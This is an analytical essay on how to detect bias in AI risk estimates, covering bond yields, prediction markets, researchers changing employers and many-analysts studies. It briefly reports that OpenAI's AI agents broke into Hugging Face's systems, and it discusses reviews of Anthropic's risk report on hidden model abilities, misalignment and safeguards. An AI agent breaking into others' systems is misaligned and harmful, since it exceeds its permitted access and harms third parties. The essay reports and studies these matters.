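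Few traders can wait 20 years to be proved right, but they may not have to. If the yield on a 20-year bond that pays everything at the end rises from 3% to 5%, its price falls by 32%, so a trader who bet on that rise would profit as soon as other investors changed their minds. Chow and colleagues estimated that traders could make a trillion dollars in the US Treasury market alone if investors were underestimating AI. However, a fund manager whose clients leave after two bad years may be unable to hold the bet long enough. A trader who correctly expects extinction would also benefit only if other investors came to agree early enough for the trader to spend the money.

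Interest rates also depend on many things besides AI. Longer retirements lower them because people save more, and government borrowing raises them. Uncertainty about growth lowers them because people save as a precaution. In a version of the formula that Chow and colleagues give, with θ equal to 1, this reduction is half the variance of growth. If investors thought growth had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate would fall by two points, which would offset the effect of a 2% yearly risk of extinction.

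The formula requires only that people save somewhat less when there is a chance that their savings will be wasted, not that they go on a spending spree. Some people doubt that anyone facing doom would go on such a spree, because a sensible person might plan for survival, the only case in which plans are useful.

Disasters that leave survivors are a bigger difficulty. Chow and colleagues note that economists think such disasters lower real interest rates, because people save to protect themselves. The LEAP survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, which most people could survive, so investors who took that danger seriously might push yields down.

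### Betting on extinction

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents normally suggests a probability of about 10%. This does not work for extinction, because a contract that pays if humanity dies out by 2036 pays when nobody is left to spend the money. It is worthless to anyone who plans to hold it, whether the probability of extinction is 0.1% or 50%.

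A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct within ten years could still trade well above zero. Suppose enthusiasts push its price to 10 cents. A sceptic who bets against them puts up 90 cents and collects $1 in ten years if there is no extinction, a return of 1.1% a year. Ten-year Treasury bonds yielded 5.07% in early December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), so the sceptic would do better to buy bonds. If the exchange pays no interest on stakes, betting against extinction beats bonds only when the contract costs more than 39 cents, so any lower price could persist whatever traders believed. If the exchange did pay interest at the bond rate, sceptics would sell the contract at any price above zero. So would people who thought extinction likely, because they would lose the bet only when money no longer mattered.

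A workable bet has to pay the worried person first. A sceptic could hand over $100 today in return for a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. At 5% interest, the sceptic would want at least $163. A worried person who puts the risk at 20% over the decade might agree to repay as much as $204, since they see a 20% chance of never having to pay. This bet is a loan at between 5% and 7.4% a year, so the analyst is again studying interest rates. The sceptic also has to trust the worried person not to spend everything before the debt is due.

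### Contracts on nearer events

Contracts on smaller or earlier events avoid most of this problem. For example, an exchange could offer a contract on whether an AI accident will kill at least 50 people by 2030, and the winners could collect. But the contract's price can still differ from the event's probability. Andrews and Farboodi show that the price ratio of two assets that pay on the same date depends only on what investors expect in scenarios where money still has value on that date.

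Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major AI disaster by 2030, and half of such disasters would kill everyone. Traders care only about the 95% of cases with survivors, and a disaster happens in 5 of every 95 such cases. The contract would cost 5.3% of the price of a safe bond that pays $1 on the same date, which is about half the true probability of 10%.

The price can also be too high. Suppose instead that everyone would survive the disaster but become poor enough for an extra dollar to matter twice as much. The contract would then be useful as insurance:

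price relative to a safe bond = (0.10 × 2) ÷ (0.10 × 2 + 0.90 × 1) = 18%

Neither distortion matters much for contracts on test scores or product releases, because these events hardly affect most people's wealth. Prices for these contracts can reflect new information quickly. Björkegren mentions an active market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5. Its price began to rise on August 3, 2025, and the model came out on August 7. If the early buyers had inside information, the price reflected knowledge that outside researchers lacked.

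Such contracts give analysts a benchmark before the outcome is known. If company staff put the chance of a serious accident at 5%, academics put it at 12% and the contract implies 11%, analysts can see immediately that the staff's estimate is the outlier. However, the comparison covers only that accident, and someone still has to decide whether AI caused it. It also shares the main weakness of scoring near-term forecasts, which is that skill at forecasting accidents in 2030 may not carry over to forecasting extinction by 2100.

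### Traders with AI shares

Traders who own AI shares may buy prediction market contracts as insurance, which can push prices above the probabilities those traders believe. Suppose an investor would lose $300,000 if Congress stopped companies from training large models. Contracts that each pay $1 in that event would offset the loss, so the investor might pay 15 cents for each one even if they believe the probability is only 10%. If few traders wanted this protection, others would sell to them until the price fell back to about 10 cents. But many people own shares in AI companies, either directly or through pension and index funds. If most traders want the same insurance, the price will stay too high and make a ban look more likely than traders believe it is.

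Some traders might also want to influence opinion. In a small market, someone with $10 million in AI shares could spend $50,000 to hold down the price of a contract on AI accidents, hoping that journalists and officials would quote it. Other traders could profit by buying the contract, but only if they noticed the low price and the exchange let them bet enough. The Treasury market is far too large to manipulate with $50,000. Researchers who own AI shares may have the same motive, without a trader's risk of losing money when they are wrong.

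Share prices are a poor measure of risk. Chow and colleagues point out that extinction would make shares worthless along with everything else, and that faster growth could raise interest rates enough to reduce the present value of future profits. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting change in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's share price around model releases.

Spending by AI companies suggests different expectations about AI than bonds do. The five largest American technology firms made $380 billion in capital investments in 2025. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) argue that the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The firms' managers therefore have a lot to lose if AI disappoints, which makes their optimism about growth more credible but doesn't reveal what they think about extinction.

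### What a gap between researchers and markets means

Suppose an analyst infers from bond prices that investors put the yearly risk of extinction at zero, while company researchers put it at 0.1% and academics at 0.5%. Comparing both groups with the market figure doesn't change the 0.4 percentage point gap between them. The market figure can only add information about a bias that both groups share, and only if its own error is small compared with their estimates.

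That error is probably too large for bond yields to show whether investors would agree with a researcher who puts the risk at 5% by 2100 or one who puts it at 20%. Economists cannot explain most of the one-percentage-point rise in the natural rate of interest since 2020. An unexplained rise of one point could hide a yearly extinction risk of 1%, which adds up to about 10% over ten years and 52% by 2100.

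More extreme estimates are easier to compare with interest rates. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years is a yearly risk of about 7%. If investors believed this, the formula would put the ten-year real yield near 10%, but it is 2.95%. Investors therefore do not share that view, unless something else is holding yields down by several percentage points.

This still would not show who is biased, because the researcher may be exaggerating or investors may have paid little attention to the evidence. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues left open whether transformative AI was decades away or investors were badly wrong. Contracts that settle within a few years can help decide between such explanations. Suppose company researchers repeatedly gave accidents a lower probability than the market did. If accidents then happened about as often as prices implied, the researchers would have shown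 a bias towards reassurance on those questions. If accidents were as rare as the researchers expected, the traders would have been wrong.

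## Following researchers whose employer or funding changes

Analysts could follow the same people as they change employer or lose a grant to find out whether a job at an AI company changes what people think about risk, or whether companies hire people who already thought that way. Market prices cannot show this. Studies of this kind in finance suggest that employers reward optimism, and that some people start trying to please a new employer before they join it. The best-known moves in AI are harder to learn from, because they were mostly resignations by people who were already worried.

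### Comparing movers with people who stay

If researchers' risk estimates rise after they change jobs, the cause may be the job or something else that happened in the meantime, such as the release of a better model. The difference-in-differences design deals with this by subtracting the change among similar people who stayed where they were. In log-odds:

effect of the move = (movers after − movers before) − (stayers after − stayers before)

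Suppose an analyst surveys a group of academics twice, two years apart, and some of them join AI companies in between.

| Group | Before | After | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a company | 10% | 9% | −0.12 |
| Stayed at a university | 6% | 9% | +0.44 |

The effect of the move is −0.55. If the academics who joined companies had followed the same path as those who stayed, their risk estimate would have risen to 14.7%. A single survey at the end would have shown both groups at 9% and no sign of influence, because the academics who moved started out more worried.

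Subtracting each researcher's earlier risk estimate from their later one removes the effect of anything about them that stays the same, such as a gloomy temperament, but it doesn't show whether the change in employer or funding brought their estimates closer to the truth.

The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had moved. People who move because they changed their minds break this assumption. Suppose a company engineer sees the test results for a new model, raises their risk estimate from 5% to 20% and resigns, while the estimates of colleagues who stay rise from 5% to 7%. The formula gives an effect of +1.2, as if leaving had more than tripled the engineer's odds, even though the change of mind caused the departure. Repeated surveys before the move can reveal this problem if the movers' estimates were already diverging from the stayers'.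 A yearly survey would miss a change of mind that led to a resignation within weeks.

New employees of an AI company may also see evidence that researchers who didn't change jobs lack. One way to check is to see whether the employees' risk estimates change when they leave the company. If salary or shares had lowered their estimates, the estimates should rise once the money stops, whereas people who learned something from an unreleased model will still know it. However, friendships and habits of thought can also outlast a job, so estimates that stay low could still reflect bias.

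### Financial analysts and AI academics

Stock analysts are a useful precedent because they publish dated forecasts, change employers often and face pressure to be optimistic. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were 52% more likely than others to move up to a more prestigious brokerage. With accuracy held constant, analysts whose forecasts were often above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy had less effect on these moves when analysts covered shares that their own brokerage had helped to sell.

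These results concern who gets the better jobs, not how a new job affects a researcher's forecasts. If AI companies also preferred to hire researchers with reassuring views, ambitious academics would have a reason to lower their risk estimates before applying.

Some analysts seem to court future employers through their research. In *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts*, Lourie (2019) studied analysts who took jobs at companies they had covered. In their last year as analysts, they were more optimistic than other analysts about the company that hired them and more pessimistic about other companies. According to Business Insider, Lourie found no such change among analysts who spent at least a year in another job before joining a company they had covered. This supports the explanation that the first group was courting an employer, but Lourie could not completely rule out innocent explanations,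 such as analysts applying to a company because they had come to admire it.

Such early adjustment would make the effect of a move look too small. If 0.30 of the 0.55 drop in the example happened while the academics were looking for company jobs, their answers to a survey at the end of that period would already reflect it, and the analyst would find an effect of only −0.25. The "before" answer should therefore come from well before anyone applies.

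*The impact of all-star analyst job changes on their coverage choices* (Clarke, Khorana and colleagues, 2007) studied star analysts who switched investment banks. Banking relationships influenced which companies these analysts covered, but there was no evidence that the analysts became more or less optimistic after moving. This is evidence against a strong effect of employers on forecasts. But the old and new banks may have wanted the same optimism, so the switch may hardly have changed the analysts' incentives. Moving from a university to an AI company changes a researcher's incentives more.

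A new job can also affect forecasts for reasons unrelated to money. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that analysts' forecasts herd strongly after a change of employer, possibly because the new workplace is unfamiliar. An academic worried about AI risk who joins a company might give a more conventional estimate just because the job is new. To allow for this, a study could use academics who moved between universities as a second comparison group.

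Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues used difference-in-differences to study AI academics who moved to industry in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021). The academics' influence, measured by citations, rose at first, but the gain shrank the longer they stayed. Highly cited academics and those working on deep learning were more likely to move, so the movers were not typical to begin with. Citations don't measure views on AI risk, but the same comparison would work with risk estimates.

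### Well-known moves in AI

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and began warning publicly about AI. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers without considering how this affected Google. He also told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. His beliefs had therefore already changed by the time leaving Google made him freer to speak, and we cannot tell from his public statements alone how much each change contributed to his warnings.

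Daniel Kokotajlo was concerned about AI before he joined OpenAI and remained so after he left. In 2021, before joining, he put the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 65%. In June 2024, two months after leaving, he told the New York Times there was a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. The questions differ, but the two estimates are only 0.23 apart in log-odds.

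Kokotajlo's forecasts for the arrival of AGI show how a poor comparison can mislead. Between January 2024 and April 2025, his median moved one year later, from 2027 to 2028. Eli Lifland, who did not work at OpenAI, moved his seven years earlier, from 2038 to 2031. Subtracting Lifland's change from Kokotajlo's would imply that leaving OpenAI pushed Kokotajlo's date back by eight years. But Lifland started with a much later date and had more room to move. The two also worked together on "AI 2027" after Kokotajlo left OpenAI, so Kokotajlo may have influenced Lifland's forecasts, which were supposed to show how his own would have changed if he had stayed.

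Moves into companies would be just as informative. Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder, joined Anthropic in early 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so his family had a stake in the company years before it employed him. An analyst who dated the change from his hiring would place it too late.

Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in 2025. If he re-estimated the probabilities of the six premises in his 2021 report, an analyst could see which had changed, though one person's answers would be little evidence of how companies affect researchers' estimates in general.

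### Changes in belief and changes in speech

People who leave a company may sound more worried because they changed their minds or because they can now say what they already thought. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there had been a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. According to another Fortune article (2024), he wrote that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He also expected outsiders to take his warnings more seriously once he no longer worked in the industry, which gave him a reason to speak up after leaving even if his views had not changed.

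Researchers who leave a company may still be restricted in what they can say about it. Former OpenAI employees wrote in 2024 that the company had made them give up the right to criticise it or risk losing vested shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. Former employees who keep their shares also still have a financial interest in the company, so an analyst needs to record both speech restrictions and shareholdings.

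Private answers would help to separate belief from speech. In this example, two people leave a company and make identical public statements.

| | Private, before | Public, before | Private, after | Public, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their mind | 5% | 5% | 15% | 15% |
| Became free to speak | 15% | 5% | 15% | 15% |

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, separated sincere from strategic optimism by comparing each analyst's stock recommendations with the same analyst's earnings forecasts. Sincere optimists tend to be positive in both. Strategic optimists, who want to please a company's management or attract small investors, give overly positive recommendations but less optimistic forecasts. The strategic pattern was common, especially where analysts had stronger incentives to distort. Someone studying bias in AI risk research could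 compare what people tell a newspaper with what they say in an anonymous survey.

Anonymity is hard to guarantee because a survey that follows people over time has to link their answers, and only one person may have moved between two particular employers in a given year. An independent organisation could hold the names and publish results only for large groups.

A list experiment gives respondents more protection. A random half of them count how many of four harmless statements they agree with. The other half do the same with those four plus "AI has more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe". Nobody reveals which statements they agree with, and the difference between the two average counts estimates the share who agree with the fifth. With 400 people in each half and a standard deviation of 1 in the counts, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the method suits large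 groups and not individual researchers who change jobs or funders.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI said on October 1, 2026 that it had parted ways with three employees. They were Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures. The three dispute this explanation.

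NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the accounts of Korbak, Balesni and Wang. That summer, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine its records of the incident. Korbak, the researchers' technical contact, said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

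OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It said in an internal memo that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

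These accounts do not establish why OpenAI dismissed the three. But if their former colleagues believe that contact with outside safety groups can get them fired, they have a reason to keep quiet, even if they are wrong. The three researchers said their dismissals were already having this effect, though they are not neutral. Some staff had been willing to speak publicly before the dismissals. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, though signing with so many others is probably safer than speaking alone.

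Current and former employees of AI companies signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 letter whose text VentureBeat published. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while five of the seven former OpenAI employees gave their names.

Caution among people who stay can distort a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose all of a company's staff publicly put the risk at 10%. After a colleague is dismissed, those who stay say 7%, while someone who has left still says 10%. The comparison then gives leaving an effect of +0.39 in log-odds. An analyst might conclude that people become more alarmed after they leave, when only those who stayed had changed, by becoming more careful about what they said.

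### Changes outside the researcher's control

Moves that people do not choose are more informative, because a change of view cannot have caused them. In *Competition and Bias*, Hong and Kacperczyk studied 15 brokerage mergers, which affected 948 stocks. Merging brokerages often dismiss one of two analysts who cover the same company, for reasons unrelated to other analysts' forecasts. Compared with similar stocks, the affected stocks lost about one analyst each, and their average forecast became more optimistic by 0.15% of the share price. An ordinary regression without the mergers had estimated the effect of losing an analyst at no more than 0.02%. Forecasts for the two groups of stocks had not been diverging before the mergers, and analysts at other brokerages also became more optimistic. The study measured the effect of weaker competition, not of a new employer, but it shows that a simple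 comparison can give a very different estimate from a natural experiment.

The table ranks possible natural experiments in AI, starting with those the researcher controls least.

| Change | What the researcher controls | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the FTX Future Fund | Almost nothing | Grantees could turn to similar funders |
| A funder withdraws or changes priorities | Little | The funder may be reacting to the research |
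| A company dissolves a team | Whether to stay | Pay and shares may not change |
| A share sale or stock-market listing | How much to sell | Selling may reflect beliefs about AI |
| A voluntary move | Almost everything | The change of view may come first |

The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began in February 2022 and had made an estimated $32 million in AI safety grants by August. It closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to AI. The loss was substantial, since Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, spent about $73 million on AI safety that year. An analyst could compare how estimates of AI risk changed after the closure among the Future Fund's grantees and among Open Philanthropy's. If the Future Fund's money had encouraged higher estimates, its grantees' estimates should have fallen relative to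 those of Open Philanthropy's grantees.

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, but both groups of grantees saw it, so its effect cancels out unless the groups reacted differently. A bigger problem is that many who lost grants could apply to Open Philanthropy or another funder with similar views, which would leave their incentives almost unchanged. FTX's founder was also a prominent supporter of effective altruism, so the scandal may have affected the comparison group too. The XPT forecasts, collected between June and October 2022, could serve as the "before" answers if enough of the participants had depended on FTX.

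Other funders usually give more warning, and may withdraw because the research disappointed them. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one avoids much of this problem. The two groups should be similar except for the money, provided the funder did not choose between them based on their views about risk.

In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, after both its leaders left. Members who moved to other teams kept the same employer, so following them would test the effect of a new role and new colleagues more than the effect of money.

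A share sale changes people's finances without changing their jobs. Employees who sell have less to lose if the company's value falls, but those who expect trouble may be the most eager to sell. If only people who have held shares for two years may sell, an analyst can reduce this problem by comparing staff who have held shares for 25 months with staff who have held them for 23, whether or not the eligible staff sell. A stock-market listing is less useful because it affects all shareholders at about the same time, though an analyst could still compare employees with large and small holdings.

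### The data a study would need

To apply this design to AI risk, analysts would have to run a panel survey, asking the same people the same question every few months. They would record each person's employer, funders, shareholdings and any job applications. Knowing about the applications would let them choose a baseline answer from well before a move. They would also ask movers why they moved, collect their public statements and continue to survey them after they left an employer.

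The number of movers limits what such a panel can detect. If changes in individual estimates have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and there are ten stayers for every mover, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 would take about 35 movers. LEAP's first waves included 339 experts in four professions. If 5% of them moved between universities and companies each year, LEAP would have enough movers in about two years. This counts moves in both directions and assumes that joining a company and leaving one have equal and opposite effects. If only one move in ten was outside the person's control, it would take about 20 years to observe 35 such moves, or two years with a panel ten times as large.

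## Giving the same evidence to many analysts

Even a large panel would need years to record enough job changes, and people who change jobs may see evidence that others don't. A quicker approach is to give people with different employers the same evidence and compare their conclusions. Any differences cannot then be due to access to different data. Social scientists who gave many analysts the same data found wide disagreement, but they dispute whether the analysts' own views explain it. The closest examples in AI are a forecasting group that changed its own model and an outside organisation that reviewed a company's risk report.

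### Two designs

In a many-analysts study, an organiser gives independent teams one dataset and one question. Each team chooses its own methods and reports its answer without seeing the other teams' answers. In a multiverse analysis, one team lists the choices that a reasonable analyst could make and runs every combination, so five choices with two options each produce 32 results.

Both designs separate the evidence from the analyst:

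team's estimate = result of a typical defensible analysis + effect of the team's choices + mistakes

All the teams have the same data, so the first term cancels when we compare their estimates. The multiverse shows how far the second term can change an estimate without anyone making a mistake.

An analyst can then give each team a position, which is the percentage of defensible results that are lower than the team's own. Suppose the 32 results are estimates of risk. A company team whose estimate is higher than 4 of them is at 12.5%, and a university team whose estimate is higher than 24 is at 75%. A single pair could differ this much by chance, but if company teams were usually lower than university teams, affiliation would predict the teams' choices. If positions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their standard deviation is 29 points, so a study would need about 58 teams of each kind to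 have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 15 points.

Unlike a comparison of averages, this method can reveal a lean that all the teams share. If company and university teams both averaged 80%, both would be favouring choices that raise the estimate. The middle of the range depends on who wrote the list of choices, so it can't be treated as the true level of risk. Listing ten variants of one method that gives high estimates, for example, would move the middle upwards.

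### Red cards and immigration

In the best-known many-analysts study, published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds of a red card for darker-skinned players ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 times those for lighter-skinned players, with a median of 1.31. The analysts' earlier beliefs about the answer did not readily explain the differences in their results.

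Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and concluded that results had differed because teams interpreted an imprecise question in different ways and so estimated different things. With one precise question and explicit reasoning about causes, the results varied only within a narrow range.

A later experiment by Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2022) came closer to a test of bias, because the participating researchers answered questions about their politics before they saw any data. Working in teams, they tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Breznau and colleagues concluded that "researcher characteristics do not explain outcome variance". Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed 1,253 estimates by 71 of the teams and reached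 the opposite conclusion.

The table shows their results. A positive estimate means that immigration raises support for social programmes. The adjusted figures control for team size, experience and academic discipline. The peer scores are ratings of the methods by other participants, who had not seen the results.

| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate | Adjusted difference from moderate teams | Average peer score |
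|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 31 | +0.014 | +0.027 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | – | +0.35 |
| Against | 9 | −0.019 | −0.057 | +0.03 |

The adjusted gap between teams in favour of immigration and teams against it was 0.085, enough to move a result from the 16th percentile of all estimates to the 63rd. Five analysis choices explained about two-thirds of the gap, including whether to measure immigration as the number of foreign-born residents or as yearly arrivals, and whether to use every available country. No single choice mattered much, but only teams against immigration used the combinations that gave the lowest estimates, and only teams in favour used those that gave the highest.

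The two analyses had different results because the original controlled for the teams' choices of method. Controlling for these choices hides any effect ideology has through them, just as controlling for familiarity with AI risk can hide an employer's influence.

This pattern can arise without cheating. Borjas and Breznau suggest that researchers may stop looking once they find a result that makes a good story. Suppose 30% of defensible analyses give the answer a researcher likes. A researcher who runs up to five, chosen independently, and stops at the first one that gives that answer has an 83% chance of reporting it. The experiment did not record which analyses teams tried and dropped, so it can't confirm this explanation. A study of AI risk could record them automatically.

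### A dispute about four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error. The adjustment for discipline compares each team with others in the same category. Four teams were each the only team in their category, so their 80 estimates, which contradicted the ideology hypothesis, had no influence on the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include these teams in the comparison, the effect was no longer significant. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that there was no coding error and that the criticism does not require them to change their conclusions.

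In a multiverse analysis, Borjas and Breznau tried 883 versions of their analysis and found an ideology effect in 88.2% of them, at a lenient significance threshold (p < 0.10). According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a summary of the criticism, Auspurg and Brüderl ran their own with 84 versions and found a significant effect only in the original version and two similar ones. Neither side's share of significant versions is the probability that the effect is real. Hundreds of versions can depend on the same disputed choice, and if that choice is wrong, it affects all of them, so each side's share mostly reflects which choices it considered reasonable.

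The evidence for an ideology effect is therefore weak. The unadjusted gap is only 0.033, just nine teams were against immigration, and the result may depend on how four teams are treated. Borjas and Breznau call their work exploratory, and wrote in City Journal that the average skew was small, although the extremes stood out.

A reader of the summary also pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will reduce support for welfare, so not everyone who favours immigration wants a positive estimate. Forecasts of fast AI progress are just as ambiguous.

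### A small multiverse on time horizons

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on METR's time horizon, the measure of task length that LEAP's panellists forecast. In March 2025, METR estimated that the best model had a time horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months since 2024.

To estimate when the horizon will reach 167 hours, roughly a month of work, an analyst has to choose a success rate and a period over which to measure the trend. The estimate also depends on the set of tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The table extends each trend from March 2025, on the simplifying assumption that the new tasks shorten both doubling times by the same proportion and leave the starting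 horizons unchanged.

| Success rate | Trend fitted from | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2019 | July 2029 | August 2028 |
| 50% | 2024 | September 2027 | March 2027 |
| 80% | 2019 | September 2030 | July 2029 |
| 80% | 2024 | May 2028 | September 2027 |

The dates span three and a half years. The fitting period matters most, moving the date by 17 to 28 months. The task set and the success rate each move it by 6 to 14 months. Someone who wanted an early date could fit the recent trend on the expanded tasks at a 50% success rate and justify each of those choices.

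But completing month-long tasks half the time is a different milestone from completing them 80% of the time, so the two success rates answer different questions. Auspurg and Brüderl made a similar point about the red cards. An organiser should therefore choose one success rate before giving the data to any team. At 50%, the remaining choices still leave a range of 28 months.

The choice of starting value for the 80% horizon seems to matter less. In a reanalysis published in 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that METR's results fit a model in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under that model, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon (log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 = 0.32), compared with a quarter in METR's estimate. Starting from 19 minutes instead of 15 would bring the dates in the bottom two rows forward by only one to two and a half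 months.

New evidence can also rule out part of a multiverse. An 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 would grow to one hour by May 2026 if it doubled every seven months, and to 2 hours 50 minutes if it doubled every four. In May 2026, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for the Mythos preview, which is much closer to the second figure. The task set had changed in the meantime, but the difference is large enough to favour the recent trend, and an analyst would now need a good reason to keep fitting the trend from 2019.

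### When a forecasting model changes

The AI Futures Project's model, which originally relied on these time horizons, shows how much analysts' choices can move a published forecast. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version did. Much of the change came from a new assumption that AI would speed up research less in the years before it could do all the coding, so the later date was not necessarily a sign that AI progress had slowed sharply.

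To separate new evidence from new choices, a forecaster can run both versions of a model on both sets of data. The dates here are invented:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2028 | 2029 |
| New model | 2031 | 2032 |

In this example, the forecast moved by four years, one because of evidence and three because of the forecaster's choices. If the new data moved the old model's forecast by one year and the new model's by three, the split would depend on whether the forecaster changed the data or the model first, and they should report both splits. Without such a table, critics can attribute the whole revision to whichever cause suits them.

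In 2026 the group added two more ways to forecast full automation, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the simplest version of the second, Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

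Changing one input at a time shows which matters most. The wait falls to 15 months with a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Kokotajlo derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff. It rises to 44 months with a current speed-up of 1.04, which he considered close to the lowest plausible value. The surveyed staff also have a stake in the answer. Kokotajlo thought they probably overestimated the speed-up, but a constant exaggeration would affect the estimated doubling time much less than the estimated size of the speed-up.

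He found it reassuring that all three methods gave roughly the same date, but one person had chosen the inputs for all three. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming its existing views, and said its members had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. Eli Lifland had seen the simplified model's results before setting his. A many-analysts study would also ask people with different employers and views to choose inputs, and would lock their choices before running the model.

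### Anthropic and METR on the same risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses whether its models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit any harm. Anthropic rated the risk as low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised the rating because of uncertainty rather than new evidence, and thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

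METR's staff then assessed the company's internal version of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's rating, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

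Two analysts can therefore give the same rating today and still disagree about the future. Suppose each multiplies three probabilities, with numbers invented for the purpose:

| | Analyst who trusts the training | Analyst who relies on limited capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Models are capable enough to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 1% |
| They are misaligned, if capable enough | 2% | 20% |
| Safeguards fail, if both are true | 20% | 20% |
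| Risk today | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| Risk once models are certainly capable enough | 0.4% | 4% |

Comparing only the overall ratings would show no difference between these analysts, even though one's estimate is ten times the other's once capabilities no longer protect anyone. A many-analysts study should therefore collect each analyst's premises as well as their conclusion.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but, unlike Anthropic, thought that models covered by the report had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Part of the disagreement was about wording. As Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the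 private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Although both descriptions fit the number, Anthropic's sounds more reassuring, but a single choice like this is only slight evidence of bias.

These reviews lacked the independence that a many-analysts study requires. METR's staff read Anthropic's argument before forming their own view, which may have pulled their estimates towards the company's. Anthropic could also veto the misalignment review or redact parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed during the company's checks. For its earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) published both the original version and an update covering changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see what METR thought before the company responded. A stronger design would give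 outside analysts the evidence and show them the company's conclusion only after they had recorded their own.

### AI agents as analysts

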